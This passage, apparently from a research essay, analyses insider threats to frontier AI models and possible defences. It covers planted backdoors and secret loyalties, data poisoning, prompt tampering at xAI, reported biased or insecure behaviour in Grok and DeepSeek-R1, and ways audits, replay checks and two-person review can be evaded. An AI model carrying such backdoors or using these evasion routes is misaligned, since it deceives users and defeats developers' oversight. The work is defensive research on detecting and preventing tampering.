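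These are judgements, given without probabilities or a time period. The categories also overlap. If a foreign agency recruits an engineer, the attack counts as both state and insider, so some of the risk that Banerjee and Aarne assign to states is also insider risk.

Writers on secret loyalties tend to worry most about company leaders and states, the principals that *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* names first. That worry is partly about how dangerous these actors would be, so it is compatible with ranking them low for likelihood. An engineer with a grudge might be more likely to try something than a chief executive, but a chief executive could gain far more if every later model stayed secretly loyal to them.

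The legal and career risks are also decent reasons to expect that few insiders would try. An insider working for a foreign government would face prosecution for economic espionage. For anyone else, Banerjee and Aarne think the most likely charge is computer fraud, but they know of no case that has tested whether that law covers an employee who corrupts a model using legitimate access. Even without a conviction, an employee caught doing this would probably never work at a frontier company again.

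Planting a trigger also takes a lot of work, particularly if the goal is a secret loyalty. The attacker has to make the model pursue the right person's interests without making it behave strangely in other ways, and then hope that months of further training don't remove the loyalty. They also have to test whether it worked, and a colleague might notice the tests. This may be too much for one person without a lot of help from AI. An attacker who wants power might also reasonably wait until models are capable enough to be worth controlling.

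But these difficulties are much smaller for a narrow trigger. The Bluebird backdoor doesn't require the model to understand anybody's interests, and an insider could add it near the end of post-training, when little training remains to weaken it. A developer also can't count on screening the data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

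The number of insiders matters as well. Suppose that $n$ people have enough access, and each has a small, independent chance $p$ of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If there are 1,000 such people and each has a one in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one of them tries is about 9.5% a year. The numbers are invented, and most attempts might fail. But even a manager who is right to trust each colleague could be mistaken in assuming that nobody will try. John Kelsey's confidence in the people who worked on Dual EC was reasonable in much the same way.

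### Changing a chatbot's instructions

The clearest public case of an insider at a frontier company secretly changing a model's behaviour comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Early on 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. According to the company's statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), somebody had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

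xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) noted. If both accounts are accurate, people evaded or ignored the company's controls twice in about three months. In July a task force asked xAI, in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, what testing it does before updating Grok and whether it had followed a different process on 14 May. By then xAI had also attributed a comment that the task force described as Holocaust denial to an unauthorised modification.

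So an insider, or someone with an insider's access, probably got past a review and altered what a frontier model told the public. Outsiders have only xAI's account of this, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff responsible. Unlike a backdoor, the change had no trigger, it showed up in unrelated conversations, and xAI could undo it by restoring the old text without touching the weights.

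xAI has since published Grok's prompts on GitHub. This helps because outsiders can compare one version with the next, though they still have to trust that xAI is running the prompt it publishes. They also can't tell from the prompts whether an insider has altered the model's weights, where a change would be much harder to read.

### Odd behaviour with no known author

In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, Grok searched X for Musk's posts about it. The Decoder reported that other users saw similar searches on abortion and US immigration, although Grok's official instructions didn't tell it to follow Musk's views.

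xAI's explanation was that the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, remembers that xAI built it, and looks for what the company or Musk has said so that it can match them. Willison reprinted this explanation, along with the news that xAI had adjusted the prompts. The company also said that the behaviour wasn't what it wanted from a "truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

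This is plausible, because the question was about what "you" think, and a model with information about who owns it might well treat the owner's view as the closest thing to an answer. But deliberate training could have produced the same searches, and nobody outside xAI can rule that out. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model, presumably Grok 4, that consulted one individual's views on some politically sensitive questions. The case shows that a model can defer to a powerful person without an explicit instruction. It is poor evidence of a secret loyalty, because the searches were visible to users, who found them within days of the release.

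DeepSeek-R1 is harder to dismiss, since its odd behaviour was less visible. CrowdStrike ran the raw model, without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add, so whatever it found was in the weights. The model refused to write code for the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. Sometimes it planned the task in detail in its reasoning and then refused. Somebody very likely trained the model to avoid such subjects, since Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values".

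The evidence for the insecure code is a little weaker than it looks from the headline figures. If the rates for the neutral and Tibetan prompts (19% and 27.2%) each came from 250 independent answers, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike tried the baseline and 120 altered wordings, so three or four of these might differ from the baseline by that much by chance. Also, another AI model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human 91% of the time on a sample of 85 answers. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, and these are the subjects on which one would expect political training to have an effect.

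CrowdStrike's innocent explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow thing changes its behaviour elsewhere. Training R1 to treat the Uyghurs as a bad subject may have taught it to behave badly whenever they come up, including when it writes a login page. CrowdStrike concedes that it lacks the information to say whether this happened.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, compares the two models. Each favoured the views of whoever had power over its developer, and in each case there is a plausible explanation in which nobody designed the specific behaviour that researchers noticed. An insider who planted such a bias could offer the same explanation if someone found it.

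### An outsider's text in the training data

Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks on model integrity are already happening "in the wild". Their example involves a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who had posted jailbreaks for more than 25 models in a GitHub repository. In early 2025, users found that DeepSeek-R1 dropped its safeguards when they referred to Pliny's work, even when the model had no internet connection. In *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), Figueroa and Pliny conclude that DeepSeek had trained the model on the repository, and they call the case data poisoning.

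The first part is fairly likely, since developers collect a great deal of text from GitHub. But they inferred it from the model's answers, and their account includes no confirmation from DeepSeek. No one trained a second copy without the repository to see whether the effect went away. R1 might have learned about Pliny from news stories and forum posts, and jailbreaks sometimes work on models even when nobody planted them. It is also unclear whether Pliny meant to poison R1 in particular or only published a collection of jailbreaks that ended up in its training data.

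A similar trick with Qwen, another Chinese model, shows how easily people can mistake the cause. Some observers thought Pliny had poisoned its training data as well. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, says the model instead used its search tool to fetch Pliny's text from GitHub during the conversation. If so, the weights contained nothing unusual. R1 couldn't have fetched the text this way if it really was offline, so its result remains the better evidence that an outsider's text can get into a released model and affect it, though it doesn't involve an insider.

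### Why the lack of reports proves little

How reassuring the silence is depends on how likely a planted trigger would have been to come to light. Let $p$ be the probability, before looking at the news, that somebody has planted one, and let $q$ be the probability that the public would know about it by now if they had. If there are no reports, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

If $p$ starts at 10% and nine out of ten planted triggers would have become public, the lack of reports lowers $p$ to about 1%. If only one in twenty would have become public, $p$ falls to about 9.5%.

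For a narrow trigger, $q$ is probably low. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that detection stayed poor overall even when auditors knew whose interests the model served. An attacker may also not have used the trigger yet, and the developer may retire the model before the trigger is ever used. For a clumsy attack, $q$ is much higher, since users noticed Grok's fixation on South Africa almost immediately. The lack of reports is therefore decent evidence that nobody has crudely tampered with a popular model, but only weak evidence against a backdoor like Bluebird.

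A developer that finds a trigger won't always disclose it either. It would have commercial reasons to remove the trigger quietly, and it might misunderstand what it had found, as Juniper did with the 2012 break-in.

Even a published discovery might not count as a confirmed case, because confirmation requires evidence that someone planted the trigger deliberately. CrowdStrike had R1's full weights and ran more than 30,000 prompts, but couldn't say why the model wrote worse code when prompts mentioned Tibet. A planted trigger could therefore already be public but mistaken for an accident of training.

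## What can records of how a model was made prove?

Good records can prove that a developer trained a model on particular data with particular code, and that nobody has altered the model since. They can't prove that the data was harmless, but auditors still need the records to confirm that they are searching the dataset the developer used.

### Signing the finished model

Most of these records rely on hashes. A hash works as a fingerprint for a file. Changing one weight in a trillion gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. If the developer digitally signs the hash, anyone can check that a model file is the one the developer signed.

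In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer announced a free tool for signing models of any size, in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. The project belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Google (2025) says the purpose is to let users verify that the model in an application is exactly the one its developers created. According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, by NVIDIA, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also built signing into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

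A signature protects against someone swapping the weights after the developer has approved them. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep checking for swaps while a model is in service, by periodically comparing the hash of its weights with the approved hash. They also warn that an attacker could replace the system prompt with one containing a trigger, which would leave the hash of the weights unchanged.

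The signature proves nothing about what happened before the signing. In Bloomberg's account of the Juniper case, the intruders changed the code on the server where the company prepared its releases. If Juniper had signed the release afterwards, the signature would have authenticated code containing the intruders' $Q$. Likewise, if an insider slips Bluebird examples into the post-training data and the developer then trains, approves and signs the model, the signature will be valid and will certify the backdoored model as genuine.

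### Records of the data and the training

Banerjee and Aarne would therefore start the records much earlier. They want developers to log every change and filter they apply to a dataset, to keep the data on storage that nobody can overwrite, and to note the source and date of each web page. If somebody later finds poisoned examples, the log shows which account added them and when. (The account's owner may not be the culprit, since intruders can steal a login.)

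They want a record of which model wrote any text that came from another model. This matters because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. This happens only if the two models share a base model. A reviewer could read every example and find nothing wrong, so a record of where the examples came from may be the only warning.

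An insider who can edit the training data may also be able to edit the record of it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), aims for tamper-proof training records, and *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes one way to make them. The developer hashes each item in the record, hashes those hashes together in groups, and repeats this until one hash is left, which the developer signs. Changing or deleting any item would change that final hash. If the groups are pairs, the developer can prove that a document was among a billion in the record by revealing the document and about 30 hashes. If somebody else already holds the signed hash, an insider can't remove poisoned examples from the record after using them without the change being detectable.

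Once somebody has found a trigger, investigators can try it on checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, to see when the behaviour appeared. With 1,000 checkpoints, they would need about ten tests if they halved the range each time, assuming the behaviour persisted once the model had learned it. They would then only have to search the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints.

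A complete record would be much larger. Banerjee and Aarne list what a developer might store at every training step, including the weights before and after, the batch of data and the random seeds. They expect storing all this to create major storage bottlenecks. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with a trillion weights is 2 terabytes. Saving a copy after each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes.

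### Why training runs don't repeat exactly

All these records could accurately preserve false information. The most direct way to check them is to repeat the training and see whether it produces the same weights, but retraining normally produces different weights even if everyone is honest.

The main reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, and gets 100 again after the next addition. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, split long sums among thousands of units. The order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and which unit finishes first.

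*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes. Some hardware rounds once where other hardware rounds twice, and some treats extremely small numbers as zero. Different chips produce different random numbers from the same seed. Changing the number of GPUs can also change the order of the training data.

These differences start out tiny, but they can affect what a model writes. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split a model across four GPUs instead of two and counted how many of its predicted tokens changed. The count was 18 times higher with a 4-bit number format, which makes training cheaper, than with the usual 16-bit one.

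An auditor who repeats part of an ordinary run therefore has to accept small discrepancies. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out that a cheat can exploit this tolerance by making many small changes that each stay within it.

### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any protocol that lets a developer convince an outside verifier of what data it trained a model on, without the verifier repeating the whole training run. In the paper's protocol, the developer hands over its data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether they are consistent with each other.

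To begin with, the developer must calculate its random seed from the dataset itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_n) \circ r\big).$$

Here the $d$'s are the training examples, $H$ is a hash function, $\circ$ means joining two strings, and $r$ is a short number that the developer picks so it can run more than one experiment. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document gives an entirely different order, so a developer can't easily invent a cleaner dataset afterwards to fit its existing checkpoints.

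The verifier then tests whether a checkpoint shows signs of training on the data that supposedly came just before it. Models briefly remember text they have just seen better than comparable text that the developer held back. If the checkpoint shows no such advantage, the developer probably skipped that data or made up the checkpoint. These tests take only 1.3% as much computing as the original training, because the verifier can sample 1% of the data. If part of the run still looks suspicious, the verifier repeats that part.

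The memory test can't reveal data that the developer left out of its declaration, because the verifier doesn't know which data to test for. Repeating the stretch of training that used the data would reveal it, but if the developer added only a few documents, the verifier has little reason to choose that stretch over another. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It can also miss small direct edits to the weights.

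The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards some outputs and penalises others. The model produces much of the data for this stage during training, so the developer can't hash that data in advance. The gap is serious because an insider has the finest control in post-training. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that two software projects have since made reinforcement learning fully reproducible, so an auditor could at least replay it.

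### Replaying some steps, or all of them

Newer systems try to make replay exact, so that an auditor can treat any difference at all as evidence of tampering or error.

ReplayAudit is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company records each training step and seals the records with hashes before it learns which steps the auditor will check. The auditor then restores the nearest earlier checkpoint and reruns the chosen steps. In a test with 100 steps, the auditor picked ten at random and found a false entry in one of their records.

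If $k$ of $N$ steps are bad and the auditor checks $s$ of them at random, the chance of checking at least one bad step is

$$1 - \binom{N-k}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s}.$$

With ten checks among 200 steps, the chance of checking at least one bad step is 5% if there is one and 41% if there are ten. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by focusing on steps with unusual statistics. This cut audit time by at least half when the cheating consisted of training too fast at certain steps. But audits took 38% longer than with purely random checks when the cheating consisted of skipping updates, which left the statistics looking normal. A careful insider would presumably try to keep them normal too. Xia's team also set the number of checks using knowledge of the cheating that a real auditor wouldn't have.

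Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, add a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replay about 1% of the updates. In their experiments, this caught undeclared data almost every time at the amounts that matter for poisoning, but that data was spread evenly through the run. If undeclared data affects $k$ updates, the chance that a replay hits one of them is $1 - 0.99^k$. That is 92% for 250 poisoned documents in 250 different updates, but 1% if all 250 are in one update. I don't know whether a backdoor would take hold from a single update, but an insider could find out. The system also relies on a small program on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the trainer can't forge or alter what it does.

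Replaying every training step would remove the element of chance. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can replay its training steps. Their software makes all supported hardware add numbers in the same order and calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. A volunteer can replay one step on an ordinary computer and check whether the result matches exactly. Judging by its length and main batch size, the run had roughly 85,000 steps, so replaying them all depends on many volunteers.

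Rhyner and colleagues found a way to make 4-bit training reproducible with less overhead. Hardware can usually add such low-precision numbers in its wider registers without rounding, and then the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Their software checks for possible rounding and recalculates any result it can't confirm is exact. They got identical results from training on AMD and NVIDIA chips over 200 steps.

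| Work | Largest model tested (weights) | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion | 1.3% of the training compute, paid by the verifier, plus any replay |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | About five times the training time |
| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion | 13–50% more training time, measured at 7 billion |
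| Rhyner and colleagues | 14 billion | 12–77% more training time |

Repeatability adds much less overhead if the hardware and its arrangement stay the same. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of only 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core software under those conditions. That would suit a developer checking its own work on its own machines better than an outsider with different ones. All the models in the table are far smaller than frontier models, so the overhead at frontier scale is uncertain.

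The Bluebird model would pass even a perfect replay if the insider had put the poisoned examples in the official dataset. The hashes would match, and every step would repeat exactly and produce the recorded, backdoored weights. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude poisoned examples in the declared data from their scope, and Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that replay doesn't remove a model's biases. Records can therefore prove how a model was trained, but not that it has no backdoor. Replay does, however, force the insider to put the poisoned examples in the declared data, where an auditor can look for them and a log can connect them to an account.

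### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A developer that won't show anyone its data could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything more. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes between systems that prove an output came from a particular model and systems that prove every training step used the data and weights the developer had committed to. An auditor would want the second kind here.

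*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is far harder to prove than ordinary use because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and builds each step on earlier ones. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion weights would need about a day per update.

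Proving something about the finished model takes much less computation than proving how it was made. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives a way to prove that a model the developer has committed to achieves a claimed score on chosen text. But if that text didn't mention Bluebird, the Bluebird assistant's score would be genuine and the proof wouldn't reveal the trigger.

### Where the random numbers come from

Exact replay also can't show whether the trainer rigged the run's random numbers, as in the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. An auditor who replays the run with those numbers will get a perfect match either way.

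The remedy is to keep the trainer from choosing the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer or several servers could supply them, or that the trainer could prove it drew them properly. If several servers supply them, each usually publishes a hash of its number before any server reveals its own, and the revealed numbers are then combined. No server can adjust its number after seeing the others, so one honest server is enough.

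A public source of randomness would also work. ReplayAudit's full design picks which steps the auditor checks using drand, a service that regularly publishes unpredictable random values, although the main prototype used local random numbers instead. A developer could choose its training seed similarly, by publishing a hash of its data and code and then using the next public value. This would show that the developer hadn't hand-picked the seed, just as a verifiably random $Q$ would have shown that nobody had hand-picked $Q$ for Dual EC. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) already ties its proofs to hashes of the dataset and starting weights, and to a public seed for selecting data.

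The developer must not be able to keep retrying until it gets a result it likes. Xia and colleagues make this a condition of their protocol. The seed in the 2023 protocol doesn't meet it, because a developer can get a new seed by changing $r$ or a comma in one document. Retrying probably wouldn't produce the backdoors in the theorems, which depend on structures that chance almost never creates or on patterns that nobody can find in honest weights, but it might produce some less demanding bias. Requiring each run to use the first public value after its registration would prevent such retrying, as long as somebody also tracked abandoned runs.

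Anyone with the seed and a generator like the one in OPEN-1B can recompute the initial weights without doing any training. Because this check would be easy, I think public randomness is worth adopting, even though no one is known to have attacked a frontier model through its initial weights. An insider could still poison the data, change the code or edit the weights afterwards.

Goldwasser and colleagues' more basic reservation is that verified training works when the customer has specified the method and the provider contributes only computing power. It is considerably harder when the provider also contributes the expertise, because the provider then decides what counts as doing the job correctly. Frontier developers are in this second position, since they choose the data, the method and nearly everything else.

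### What developers have disclosed, and what holds them back

Some large developers have made their training repeatable for reasons unrelated to sabotage. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that gives identical results from run to run and keeps pre-training, post-training and everyday use consistent to the last bit, with little loss of speed. The report says this helps with debugging, stability and consistent behaviour after post-training. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues), a joint project of the University of Michigan and ByteDance's AI group, uses exact comparisons to find hardware faults and bugs that can corrupt a run unnoticed for weeks. *DASH* (2026) calls repeatable training an increasingly standard practice in industry, but reports that it can cut throughput by up to 37.9%.

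So these companies may already have part of the technical basis for an audit. An investigator would also need the company to have kept its data, logs and checkpoints, and to be willing to show them.

Developers understandably object to the extra storage and slower training. Banerjee and Aarne also concede that many of their security measures would impose "significant productivity taxes" on researchers, who change datasets and code all the time. They think companies won't adopt the measures until they are easier to use. A verifier may also need the same expensive hardware as the developer to replay any of the training.

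Trade secrets are the hardest objection to meet, because the 2023 protocol requires the developer to show the verifier its data, code and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier paper by Yonadav Shavit, suggests avoiding this by having the verifier keep only hashes of the files. When the verifier wants to check something, the developer loads the real files onto a computing cluster that both sides have inspected. The cluster can't communicate with the outside world and keeps no data afterwards. It confirms that the files match the hashes and runs the verifier's tests.

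A company can check most insiders' work without exposing its secrets. If it suspects an engineer, its own security staff can replay the training. But if the suspect is an executive who can give those staff orders, someone outside the company has to do the checking, which puts those secrets at risk.

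## Can requiring several people's approval stop an insider?

An approval rule can stop an insider before they act, because someone else has to approve first, whereas records mostly help afterward.

Multi-party control means requiring approval from two or more independent people or bodies. Under the two-person rule, a sensitive action requires two authorised people to agree to it. Separation of duties divides a job so that nobody can finish it alone, as when one clerk enters a payment and another releases it. Either rule also makes a stolen login less useful, since an intruder would need a second one.

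### Guarding the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names like example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. DNS is organized in levels, and the keys at each level are used to certify those at the level below, starting from a single root key. Anyone who could use that root key freely could make forged answers appear valid.

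PTI, an affiliate of the non-profit organisation ICANN, looks after the key under the name IANA. It uses the key at public "ceremonies", about four times a year. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) documents one that took place in El Segundo, California, on 12 August 2026. A ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. IANA publishes a script of the steps, along with the signing computer's operating system and its hash, so that anyone can check the software.
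2. Staff with separate roles gather in a secure room. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), these include an administrator, people who control the safes, and inside and outside witnesses.
3. Volunteers called Crypto Officers bring the physical keys to safe deposit boxes, which hold the credentials for signing.
4. Credentials from three of the seven officers activate a tamper-resistant device that contains the root key.
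5. The device signs the keys that the directory's top level will use for the next quarter.
6. IANA publishes the logs, the camera footage and a copy of the script with notes on what happened.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the seven officers to come from separate organisations. None may have ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the top level of the directory. *Trusted Community Representative Roles* adds that the officers report to the wider internet community on whether IANA ran the ceremony properly. An outside auditor examines the operation every year, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Document Management Procedure* (2025).

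Under the three-of-seven rule, two corrupt officers can't activate the device, and a ceremony can go ahead with four officers absent. If each officer independently had a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be about 0.4%, and they would still need to get into the safes. Recovering certain master material from backup takes five of seven other volunteers, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC Key Rollover and the Governance of Irreversible Mistakes*.

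Ceremonies rarely follow the script exactly. One Crypto Officer, writing for the Latin American internet registry LACNIC, described a ceremony as the first in two years without an exception. The script is public and staff record the exceptions, so outsiders can ask about them.

The officers' job is fairly easy, however, because they watch a short operation and check that it follows the script. They don't have to read thousands of files and judge whether any of them will make a program misbehave a year later.

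### Approvals during a model's development

Banerjee and Aarne want multi-party authorisation for changes to datasets, updates to the filters that remove bad data, and model releases. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, recommends that at least two people approve any update to sensitive code. Sensitive code includes code that can access the weights, so the rule would cover most training code. A developer could apply the same rule to reward definitions, which determine what post-training encourages, and to the decision to promote a checkpoint to the next stage.

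| Change | What a second person could check |
|---|---|
| Training data | What the author added, where it came from and why |
| Data filters | Whether the new version still catches known bad examples |
| Reward definitions | Which outputs now score higher |
| Training code | What the new code does, by reading and testing it |
| Promoting a checkpoint | Whether it came from the approved data and code |
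| Deployment | Whether the weights and system prompt match the approved ones |

Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing filters by planting samples known to be malicious. If a filter lets them through, somebody may have weakened it. For deployment, they want a log of who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it should behave.

Suppose an engineer wants to add 10,000 coding examples to the post-training data, and 250 of them teach the Bluebird backdoor. A system along these lines might handle the request in four steps:

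1. **Author.** The engineer can't write to the dataset directly. They submit the files with a reason and a source, and the system records their account and a hash of the files.
2. **Reviewer.** The system picks somebody from another team, who examines the files and asks where they came from.
3. **Log.** If the reviewer approves, the system adds the files and records both names alongside the hash.
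4. **Check before training.** Software hashes the dataset again and refuses to start training unless it matches the approved version.

The fourth step exposes an engineer who adds the files without approval. Before training starts, only the reviewer can expose an engineer who follows the procedure.

A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen examples would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, but each poisoned example would look like an ordinary login check with a small mistake. If the reviewer recognised only one in 50 of them, reading 100 examples would expose the engineer about 5% of the time. Reading all 10,000 would very probably expose the engineer, but it would take 167 hours at a minute each.

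A reviewer who reads all the training data can still miss a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite research on "inductive backdoors", in which a model acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in its training data. Asking where the examples came from may therefore be more useful than reading them. A lone insider has to invent an origin for the examples, and a colleague can check it. If somebody finds the backdoor later, they can see in the log who gave the false origin and who accepted it.

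### Theft gets more attention than tampering

RAND's report defines five security levels by the attackers that a system should withstand. A level 1 system should withstand amateurs, and a level 2 system should withstand most opportunistic professionals. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Level 3 adds insiders and organised cybercriminals. Levels 4 and 5 cover increasingly serious state operations, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

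At level 3, it must be impossible to bypass the two-person rule for code, for example with a button that forces a change through. Security staff also review sensitive actions before they take effect. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Some of the experts it consulted thought weights couldn't be secure unless access was cut to a few dozen people at most, while others found such cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

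However, RAND's recommendations are about preventing the theft of weights, and its report explicitly sets aside protecting a model's integrity. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), is also about keeping secrets, in this case research methods.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security software. These rules were among more than 100 security controls that Anthropic said were focused on protecting the weights.

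These controls are meant to meet a standard that covers only "basic" insiders, people without access to systems that process weights. It excludes insiders who have such access or can request it, and insiders whom a state has compromised. The two-party control probably hinders these excluded insiders too, but Anthropic didn't claim it was enough to stop them. In the same document, the company said it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls and ways of bypassing them.

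The newer *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft based on RAND's level 5, does address tampering. It lists training inputs among the assets to protect because somebody could use them to plant a backdoor. Code with direct access to the most sensitive models, including training code, would have to pass testing and be digitally signed. Sensitive operations on those models would need two people's approval.

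The draft also requires developers to isolate and screen all data that arrives from outside, and to have people review what the automated screening flags. But an insider's examples may never arrive from outside. An engineer who writes them at work could put them straight into the post-training data unless another rule covered that step. (The draft is version 0.1 and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so later versions may well fill this gap.)

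The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of information security, Google DeepMind's former head of information security, and several people from Anthropic. Their help suggests the companies take the subject seriously, but it doesn't commit them to following the standard.

Rules against theft don't automatically work against tampering. A thief has to copy a huge file out of the secure system, so RAND suggests limiting how much data can leave it, for instance to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. That would make stealing a model very slow. But an insider planting a trigger brings data in, so a limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop them, and the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used amount to only about a megabyte of text.

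Approving a dataset is also much harder than approving access to the weights, because a manager has to decide whether the dataset is safe, not just whether a colleague needs access.

### Why a second approval may add little

Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a bad change with probability $p$. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that both approve it is

$$p \times p = p^2.$$

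With $p = 10\%$, that is 1%, and a third independent reviewer would cut it to 0.1%.

But reviewers in the same company often make mistakes for the same reason. They may have the same boss, who wants the data in by Friday. They may rely on the same screening tool, so that if the tool misses the poisoned examples, neither of them looks at those examples. Let $c$ be the chance that some shared cause makes every reviewer fail, and $q$ the chance that each reviewer fails independently when there is no such cause. Then

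$$\Pr[\text{both fail}] = c + (1-c)q^2.$$

If $c$ is 5% and each reviewer still fails 10% of the time overall, $q$ is about 5.3%. Both reviewers then fail together about 5.3% of the time, over five times as often as the simple calculation suggests. A third reviewer only lowers this to about 5.0%. These numbers are invented, but adding reviewers can't lower the risk below $c$. A company would do better to give the second reviewer a different boss and different tools.

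Dual EC's three approvals weren't independent, and NIST deferred to the NSA, which knew more about elliptic curves. In a training team, a reviewer who doesn't understand a change may likewise defer to its author, who often knows the most about it. The reviewer then approves the change out of trust in the author, and an insider would exploit that trust.

Collusion defeats the rule more directly. Thiergart and colleagues quote NIST's advice to consider rotating approval duties so that the same two people don't always work together. If an insider has one accomplice among 20 qualified reviewers and can choose the reviewer, the rule gives no protection. If the system picks a reviewer at random after the author submits the change, the accomplice gets it only one time in 20.

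The second person may also help without knowing that they are doing anything wrong. RAND notes that a spy can pretend to work for somebody else and invent a purpose that fits the employee's beliefs. Two employees might therefore assist the same foreign agency without either knowing about the agency or each other. Rotation helps here too, because the agency can't predict whom it will need to persuade.

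### Executives and AI agents

The hardest case inside a company is an executive who can override the rule. Software can block any change that has only one approval, whoever submits it. This is safer than a written policy, and xAI has said that somebody got around its review process for changes to Grok's prompt. But an executive could order staff to turn the software off, or could replace a reviewer who objects. RAND's level 4 calls for a security team with the authority to refuse requests to compromise on security, but the team's members still depend on the company's leaders for their jobs.

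The root key arrangement deals with this by giving credentials to people outside the organisation. ICANN's chief executive can't order the Crypto Officers to turn up, because they don't work for ICANN. An AI company could similarly let an outside body hold one of the keys needed to sign a release. That body could refuse to sign if the weights didn't match the approved checkpoint or a dataset lacked a second approval. It would need to see hashes and approval records, but not necessarily the company's training data.

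Like a Crypto Officer, this person would check the procedure, so a carefully poisoned dataset with two honest approvals would still pass. The company could also use an unsigned model internally. Even so, an executive would have to deceive or recruit more people, and each of them could report the scheme.

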